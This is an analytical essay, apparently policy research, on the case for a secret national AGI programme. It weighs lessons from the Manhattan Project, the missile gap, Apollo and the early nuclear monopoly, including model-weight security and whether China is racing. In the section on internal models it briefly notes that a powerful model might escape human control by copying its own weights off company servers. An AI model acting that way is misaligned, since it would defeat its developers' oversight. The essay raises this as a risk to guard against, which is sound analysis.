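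Unpublished methods are the closest parallel to what Fuchs passed on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), measures their value in compute. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need about a fifth more compute than the leader to match its results with methods two months old, and eight times as much with methods two years old. (These figures overstate the handicap, since a rival would also make its own discoveries.) Ord's range therefore runs from a negligible lead to a large one, and even partly effective secrecy could be worth having.

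Methods are hard to keep secret because they exist in documents, code, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak them. The experts they consulted thought that approaches through people, such as recruiting an insider, would be highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees can also reveal methods by accident, in a conference talk or a casual chat.

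The study's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, in five levels of increasing strictness. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated facilities, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on their travel and communications. Similar restrictions at Los Alamos did not stop Fuchs or Hall, who had both passed through the Army's security system and needed the information for their jobs.

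Model weights are easier to guard than a model's design. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and national security officials. An engineer can memorise a design, but the weights take up terabytes, so a theft is easier to detect or block. Most users never need to copy the weights, so a company can keep them behind a restricted system that accepts questions and returns only the model's answers. But commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

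Stolen weights are also more useful to a thief than a stolen bomb design. After receiving the plans for the plutonium bomb, the Soviets still had to build reactors. A thief with a model's weights skips the training and needs only enough computers to run it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). But companies replace their models every few months, so the thief would have to steal again to keep up.

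RAND concludes that if AI advances quickly, protecting model weights adequately will take much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. It also found that stopping a determined, well-resourced state may be impossible without government help, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. RAND's highest security level, level five, is meant for such attacks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns that level into requirements for data centres, but aims only for defences that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most companies at level two or three and estimated that reaching level five could take five years of research and development.

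### The costs

Secrecy can slow the people it is supposed to help. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and sent its findings to the United States. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British side, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Poor management was partly to blame, but in an open field the British could have published their results, and one official could not have held them up.

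An isolated team can also keep a mistake for years, as the Germans did with graphite. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. The same would apply to AI methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to reduce productivity more when it protects methods than when it protects weights, because protecting conversations and documents interferes with far more of a researcher's day.

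Safety research would probably suffer most. Outside researchers find faults in AI models by using them, publishing what goes wrong and checking one another's results. If a model is secret, only the project's staff and people it has approved can look for its faults, and they would have reasons not to report any that would delay the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal substitutes for outside scrutiny. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to refuse a new training run. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A worker who thought the project unsafe could object anonymously through a representative, with legal protection against retaliation. These measures would help, especially the board's veto, but everyone involved would still be inside the project, so outside critics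 could not find a problem that all of them had missed.

The Manhattan Project dealt badly with internal criticism. In 1941 Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a large mistake because much of the best early thinking about the bomb came from them. In July 1945 Szilard, who had begun the campaign for secrecy, and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan full terms and a chance to surrender. The petition never reached him. According to Ord, the petition encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the other signatories.

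Secrecy can also do harm beyond the project, partly by hiding dangers from the public. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

### How much secrecy is enough

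Supporters of a secret programme can concede these drawbacks and reply that theft would be worse. If private companies cannot stop a state from stealing their model weights, the United States would, under an open programme, be paying to build China's models as well as its own. This is a good argument for some secrecy, and any serious programme would have to guard its weights. Chessen and Martell partly accept the argument, since their Apollo-style plan includes government help to protect models.

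It is a weaker argument for hiding everything else. Wellerstein explains that better-informed generals such as Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, and did not expect it to stop them for ever. Judged by that aim, wartime secrecy had some success even against the Soviets.

Groves was also willing to publish. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned as a public account of the project. It described much of the work but left out key details such as the design of the plutonium bomb. Groves knew that his scientists would soon scatter and talk, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. That line was hard to draw. The first edition included a sentence about a reactor problem that Groves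 had meant to keep secret. The second edition left it out, and the Soviets noticed the omission when they compared the two.

Drawing a similar line for AI would mean keeping model weights and security arrangements secret and publishing safety findings and test results. Unpublished methods are harder to place, because they are worth protecting but the strictest protection would do the most damage to research. A programme might try to guard only its few most valuable methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because important ideas are often simple and easy to pass on.

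The government could also help companies with security without running its own AGI project. CSIS suggests that the Army form teams of counterintelligence, cyber and data specialists to show companies how foreign states try to infiltrate them. The teams would work with the FBI and civilian agencies, and the companies would still own and build the models.

### Secrecy without a state programme

AI companies already try to keep their methods and weights secret without a state programme, but they have not always succeeded. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Weights may be easier to guard than methods, but once leaked they cannot be made secret again.

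A company could also choose to become more secretive and keep its strongest models for its own staff. As in the Manhattan model, a small group would then be using the most capable AI in the world while outsiders could not examine it. Congress would also have less power over the company than over a federal programme that depended on congressional funding.

Keeping a model internal would not make it safe. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could still steal its weights, or its own developers could misuse it. A sufficiently powerful model might even escape human control before training ended, by copying its weights off the company's computers.

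## Whether the rival is really racing

When rivals work in secret, each has to guess what the other is doing. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists believed Germany was building one, but Germany had given up the attempt before the Army took over the American project. Supporters of a national AGI programme now say that China is racing to build it. The mistake about Germany is a useful comparison because it was reasonable in 1942 but much less so by 1944.

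### The German bomb programme

In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for ordinary weapons. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme that month. German research on reactors continued on a small scale. Wellerstein explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (2015) that the Germans knew roughly as much as the Americans but thought the work was harder and that anyone else was very unlikely to succeed.

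In the same month, Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but also convenient, since Compton wanted a faster American programme. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants six months later.

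Military History Now (2018), a popular history site, claims that Britain had confirmation by the summer of 1942 that the German work was still experimental, and regrets that Britain did not share it. A source at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, had reported that shipments went only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. But the American work was also experimental that summer, and much of it was at universities. A German spy who followed the uranium to the University of Chicago could have reasoned the same way and badly misjudged the American programme.

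By the end of 1943, better evidence had led British intelligence to conclude that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the programme's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. In January 1944 General Groves agreed with them that a German weapon was unlikely, but said he could not accept this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained.

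Other officials were changing their minds. Secretary of War Stimson told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but in June he told some of them that the country "had been in a serious race". In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing troops and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

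Preston (2017), in a paper from Columbia University's history department, emphasises that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before the surrender. They were not completely certain until then, but their confidence had been growing for more than a year. Meanwhile the project kept expanding, and its spending peaked about six months after the British reached their conclusion.

### Why the work went on

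Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave when the German threat faded. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory, and the Soviets were allies. Late that year, when it was clear the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home.

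Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They conceded it was worthless, but would not let him tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein notes that a biographer has suggested he also had other motives for leaving.

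Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed on the project, both before he left and long afterward. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone debate about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work was used.

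The target had changed as well. Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never had any idea the bomb would be used against Japan, and never worried about a Japanese bomb. Officials had considered Japan as a target by June 1943, when Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists tested the first bomb ten weeks later. By then the plants were running, the government had spent most of the money, and there was still a war to end. The project had lost its original justification and acquired others. The same could easily happen to a large AGI programme.

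### The missile gap

American experts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Air Force and CIA analysts predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of such missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

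In 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40, ten times as many. The Washington Post contrasts the Soviet count with predictions of 200 or more. The Army and the Navy had doubted the higher estimates, but officials sidelined both services, and the government classified the new count so highly that few people could learn of the mistake.

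Belfield and Ruhl say the American sprint hastened the arrival of these missiles, which left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This is only partly convincing, because the first Soviet test came 15 months before the first fully successful American one, so the missiles would have existed anyway. The false alarm probably had more effect on how many the United States built and how quickly.

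The two errors also differed. Germany had decided not to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union had built a missile but decided not to produce many. The Soviet decision was harder to detect because the missile tests were real. China's position in AI looks more like the Soviet case, since its companies can clearly build advanced models and the uncertainty is about what the state intends to do with that ability.

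### Were they wrong to run?

Belfield and Ruhl conclude from these two cases that very able people can sprint when they do not need to, and regret it afterwards. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND during the missile gap and later thought he had been making the danger worse. They also cite Einstein's regret, but Einstein only signed a letter, and when he called signing it his one great mistake, he added that the danger of a German bomb had given some justification for it.

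That qualification contains the main objection to their argument. In 1942 nobody in Washington could have known what Speer had heard in Berlin. An unnecessary American bomb would cost about $2 billion, but a German monopoly might lose the Allies the war, so even a modest chance of a German bomb justified the expense. Belfield and Ruhl accept this, writing that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint on the intelligence they had in 1942. They object to the poor quality of that intelligence, and want governments to gather more evidence and assess it soberly before they react.

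The objection is weaker for 1944. By then the government had a good estimate from an ally with better sources, and Groves set it aside because it could not prove that Germany had no bomb. Almost no evidence could have met that standard while the war lasted.

Kuiken, the commissioner behind the AGI proposal, reasons much as Groves did. In May 2025 he went beyond his earlier advice to expect surprises from China, saying "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). If officials always assume this, a lack of evidence for a secret Chinese programme can never reassure them.

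Some history supports Kuiken, since the first Soviet atomic test and Sputnik both came sooner than most Americans expected. He also cites a recent example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning model startled Americans in early 2025. But DeepSeek published its model for anyone to download. Americans had not been watching the company closely enough, and better attention to public sources might have prevented the surprise.

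Kuiken told the same audience that the programme would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, less than OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone. China's reaction could matter more than the expense. Kuiken dismissed the fear of starting an arms race, saying "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space", but if he is wrong, an American programme could start one.

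### The race to the Moon

Apollo was also a race, though people who prefer it to the Manhattan Project sometimes forget this. In a private, recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the landing mattered for international political reasons and that everything NASA did should serve to reach the Moon before the Soviets. Otherwise, he said, the country should not be spending so much, because "I'm not that interested in space".

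The Soviet lunar programme was real, but it started late. Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, and the Soviet leadership did not approve one of its own until August 1964. During Apollo's first three years, the Soviets were ahead in rockets but had not committed to a landing, and the American effort helped prompt them to do so. Their giant N1 rocket then failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, and Soviet officials denied for years that they had been trying to land anyone on the Moon.

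Kennedy also tried to call the race off. When he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, he suggested a joint Moon mission, without success. He proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. Khrushchev gave no formal answer, although his son later said that his father had been coming round to the idea. Kennedy was killed that November, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

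A public race is easier to question. Kennedy could reconsider Apollo openly because the public already knew about it, and Congress could do so every year. In the bomb project and the missile gap, the people who could have raised doubts either lacked the facts or could not repeat them. But a public programme reveals only one side's plans, and Americans had to learn about the Soviet Moon rocket from spy satellites. A public announcement also gives the rival a precise target to beat and makes it embarrassing for either government to withdraw.

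The Moon race was less dangerous mainly because losing would hurt a country's prestige, but the winner could not use a Moon landing to attack the loser. Even so, haste probably contributed to the launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967. A government that feared its rival would turn AGI into a weapon could not accept defeat so calmly, even if both sides worked openly, and renaming an AGI programme after Apollo would not remove that fear.

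### What Beijing is trying to do

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a full chapter to computing power. The government wants to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China could reach that target without building AGI.

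Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). He means that its leaders are convinced AI will transform the economy but have not made AGI their overriding goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper to run, get people to adopt them, and put them into cars, phones and robots. They do this partly because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is among American companies.

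R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, agrees that "race" oversimplifies the relationship. But he thinks the sense of a race is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in America, where politicians use the idea largely to justify policies after the fact. A government can feel that it is in a race even if its goal is not AGI.

The best case that China is pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, by Johnson (2025), a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation. Johnson traces AGI through eight years of Chinese policy. A 2017 national plan listed general AI among its research topics. In 2020 Beijing's city government and national ministries backed a new AGI institute, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping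 told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Johnson argues that the Chinese government sees frontier research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy, so evidence of wide use is not evidence against frontier research.

That last argument is sound, and it undermines the simplest version of Chan's view. But the documents don't fully support Johnson's title. He concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI, and he can describe the capabilities in the national action plan of August 2025 only as "AGI-adjacent". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. Much of his other evidence concerns provincial competitions and subsidies. Inner Mongolia's contest drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui's more than 300 project teams. Johnson sees central planning behind all of it, and calls the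 pursuit of AGI part of "an increasingly centralized political economy". The state support is real, but even under a central plan it is spread across many provinces and companies working separately, whereas a crash programme would concentrate the money.

Chinese companies have become more openly ambitious since then. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba already talked about AGI, and a 2026 article in The Wire China argues that two strong new models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, show that Chinese laboratories are aiming for the frontier. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

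The same post describes a November 2026 warning from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short account of their meeting gives little detail. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission while Apollo was growing fast, so neither event rules out a race. But they suggest that Beijing worries about what advanced AI might do as well as who has it.

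The evidence therefore points to a state that supports AGI research and companies that pursue it, but not to a central project with a deadline and a budget.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models are usually about half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. VandeHei estimated the gap at about half a year in September 2026, but admitted that there is no reliable way to measure it. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months.

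The gap looks almost trivial by other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October and called this the lowest on record. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 2.7% unless the two used different measures.

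Models that differ by small percentages can still differ greatly on hard tasks. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about its security cares more about a model's cyberattack ability than about how well it answers ordinary questions.

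A short lag does not show that China is racing, because following is easier than leading. Chinese companies can read American research, and American companies accuse some of them of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations. A company cannot overtake another by copying its answers, so if China pulled ahead, that would be much stronger evidence of a major independent effort than its staying seven months behind.

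### What a race would look like

One sign that China was racing would be that its laboratories stopped publishing their research, as American and British physicists had when Flerov noticed the gap in their journals in 1942. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China commission, reports that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their code and weights, and by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. One company could stop publishing for commercial reasons, but it would be alarming if several stopped at once and their best researchers moved to a state laboratory.

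China's chip policy is a second sign. A government in a hurry to build AGI would buy every advanced processor it could get and pool them. But when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. This is some of the best evidence against a sprint, because the policy gave up immediate computing power to make China less dependent on foreign chips. Beijing could also be preparing for a longer contest in which it expects to lose access to American chips anyway.

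China could hide its intentions more easily than the spending a crash programme would require. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This comparison exaggerates the national gap because it leaves out giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A crash programme would still need to multiply what China's smaller laboratories spend, and its new data centres would be about as visible from space as American ones. Electricity would not limit the programme for long, since VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years.

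Comparisons of chatbots and chip purchases might give little warning if a rival reached AGI by a different route. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a state-backed project in Wuhan that tries to reach AGI through agents that learn by interacting with the physical world, and describes plans to extend the project across the country. Claims of success would also need checking, because Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake.

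American intelligence agencies could follow all of this without an AGI programme, and Congress could make part of any programme's funding depend on what they found. The assessment would have to come from people outside the programme. In late 1943 Groves set up the group that gathered intelligence on the German bomb, so the general deciding whether the threat was still real was also running the project it had justified.

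## What being first was worth: the American nuclear monopoly and the failure of international control

Supporters of a national AGI programme assume that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The monopoly gave the United States much less power than its leaders expected. They also failed to use those four years to agree on international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under an international body instead of rival states.

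### A monopoly of very few bombs

The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948, according to the Department of Energy. It had 170 by the end of 1949, but it had lost its monopoly by then.

Usable bombs were even scarcer. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven, and none was fully assembled. The first mass-produced bomb went into production only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin. Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, an official history, describe the laboratory of early 1947 as a shell of the wartime organisation, with dilapidated buildings and intolerable housing.

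Hardly anyone knew how few atomic bombs the United States had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period's lessons for AI, describes a war plan of January 1946 that named 17 Soviet cities as targets. The planners assumed that they would have 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. None of the bases they meant to use had the pits needed to load atomic bombs onto aircraft. In February 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told its scientific advisers the size of the stockpile, but only aloud and to within 20%, and the advisers closed their notebooks to listen. When David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told President Truman the total that year, Truman was visibly shocked. The government did not release official figures until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

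### What the bomb could not achieve

American officials still expected the bomb to give them leverage. In July 1945 Secretary of War Stimson thought the United States should insist on a more liberal Soviet government before cooperating on atomic energy. By September he had recognised that the Soviets were very unlikely to agree. Secretary of State James Byrnes also took a hard line at first, but turned to cooperation late in 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The two countries went on arguing over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb.

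The bomb may have helped deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, where Soviet troops far outnumbered American and allied ones. This is hard to establish, because American commanders generally believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war anyway.

To make the monopoly last, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet bomb project, probably by force. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive war, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked: the public was tired of war, the Air Force had few bombs and poor information about where to drop them, and Soviet troops would probably have overrun much of Europe in response.

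Officials also thought they had plenty of time. From November 1945 General Groves usually said that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's high-grade uranium. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviets took almost five.

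The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful, and tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own three years later. Neither lead gave the United States enough power to stop its rival from catching up.

### From Bohr to Baruch

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first serious appeal for international control. In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, he met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, warning that there would otherwise be an arms race. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but the president mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Bohr's proposal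 also lacked any plan for checking compliance or dealing with existing bombs.

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. Their report of March 1946 started from the view that inspections alone would never be enough, because a country could hide a bomb project behind a civilian one. They proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. States could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon pointed out that denaturing was unreliable,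 and nobody has made it work since.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made four large changes to it.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Relied mainly on openness and on sharing out the plants | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack |
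| Security Council veto | No special rule | Abolished for atomic matters |
| First step | Gradual exchange of information | A survey of Soviet resources, with nothing equivalent from the United States |
| Mining and refining | The UN authority | Mostly private companies |

Under both versions the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them until then. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to disarm or open up first. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union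 and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances.

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, but it hardly mattered. Critics including Acheson pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would not settle that.

### Why the negotiations failed, and how secrecy hurt them

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have produced an agreement, because there were too many separate reasons for failure. One was that inspections thorough enough to assure Washington that the Soviets had no secret bomb project would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Another was the order of steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch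 wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American support for international control was also shallow. By mid-1946 the administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

Secrecy made international control less likely. So few people knew about the bomb before Hiroshima that hardly any serious planning for its control took place. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from properly challenging Groves's forecast of a long monopoly. Groves based the forecast partly on uranium purchases that he told almost nobody about, so others could not check his reasoning. Truman believed the forecast in early 1946, and so had little reason to bargain away a lead he expected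 to last for many years.

The public had been told so little that many people imagined a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing it, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring broke, possibly leaked by Groves himself, and support for international control dropped sharply.

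Greater openness would have improved American decisions, even if it might not have changed Stalin's mind. The United States had about nine bombs and a monopoly that would last four years, but its officials negotiated as if they had hundreds of bombs and 20 years.

### Why a later treaty worked

The superpowers eventually agreed on nuclear limits in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the treaty with Baruch's plan. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither had a monopoly to protect, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

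Defence Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four of the eight, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never built a bomb. The article describes the non-proliferation negotiations from 1965 as a tacit partnership between the superpowers.

For AI, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead, and that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. The first conclusion is well supported. The treaty is a weaker precedent for the second, because it required much less of the superpowers than Baruch had proposed. They kept their own weapons and mainly restrained other countries. A similar deal on AI might stop the most dangerous models from reaching terrorists or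 smaller states while the United States and China went on competing.

### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Hatz's review of the literature is the broadest attempt to work out what nuclear history can teach people who make AI policy. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear experience. She excluded any that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and any that made no recommendations for AI. She sorted the remaining 43 by the problem they addressed:

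- **The early years of a new technology.** These works cover the period from the discovery of fission to the Baruch plan.
- **International security.** Researchers apply ideas about arms races and deterrence to competition between the United States and China.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most doubt that anyone could copy it directly, since software is harder to monitor than uranium. Several would control advanced chips instead, though chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect.
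- **Domestic safety regulation.** Some authors would make AI developers prove that risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear regulators do with power plants.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers precise terms for describing a rivalry, and governments can see from it that they have seriously considered radical proposals before. It can also show what will not work. For example, if a nuclear policy succeeded because uranium is rare and easy to track, that is a reason not to copy it for software.

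This defence of the analogy is sensible, but her method favours the analogy. A researcher who thought nuclear history irrelevant to AI would probably not have examined a nuclear case in detail, so the review would have left their work out. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

### Could a small lead in superintelligence become a large one?

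People who expect the first country with superintelligence to win decisively can accept all of this history and reply that superintelligence would be different from nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note one important difference. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

AI could also speed up its own development. A model that could do the work of AI researchers would help build a better model, which would help build the next one faster still. A lead that is barely noticeable today could then matter a great deal. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Suppose that AI made research ten times faster, as Laye hopes his proposed AIR-10 system would. In the seven months before China reached the same point, the American project would make almost six years of progress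 at the old pace.

The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a country might be able to get past any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems.

The example depends on all research getting ten times faster. Some would not speed up that much, because experiments need chips and electricity, and AI cannot build factories and power plants ten times faster. China would also accelerate once it reached the same point, so the leader might have only seven months to do something decisive. The United States had four years after 1945 and failed to do so. AI already writes most of the code at the leading American companies, yet China is still only months behind. This is weak evidence against a runaway lead, since people still direct much of the research, but it does not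 suggest that one has begun.

### The case against a "wonder weapon"

Chessen and Martell doubt that AGI would be a wonder weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* supports them by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises by degrees, so a slightly worse model is usually still useful. A country that came second in AI would therefore lose less than a country without the bomb.

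Using AI also takes time. Everyone could see the effect of the bomb at Hiroshima at once, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. An army with a powerful new model would still have to connect it to its weapons, train its officers and find out where the model fails.

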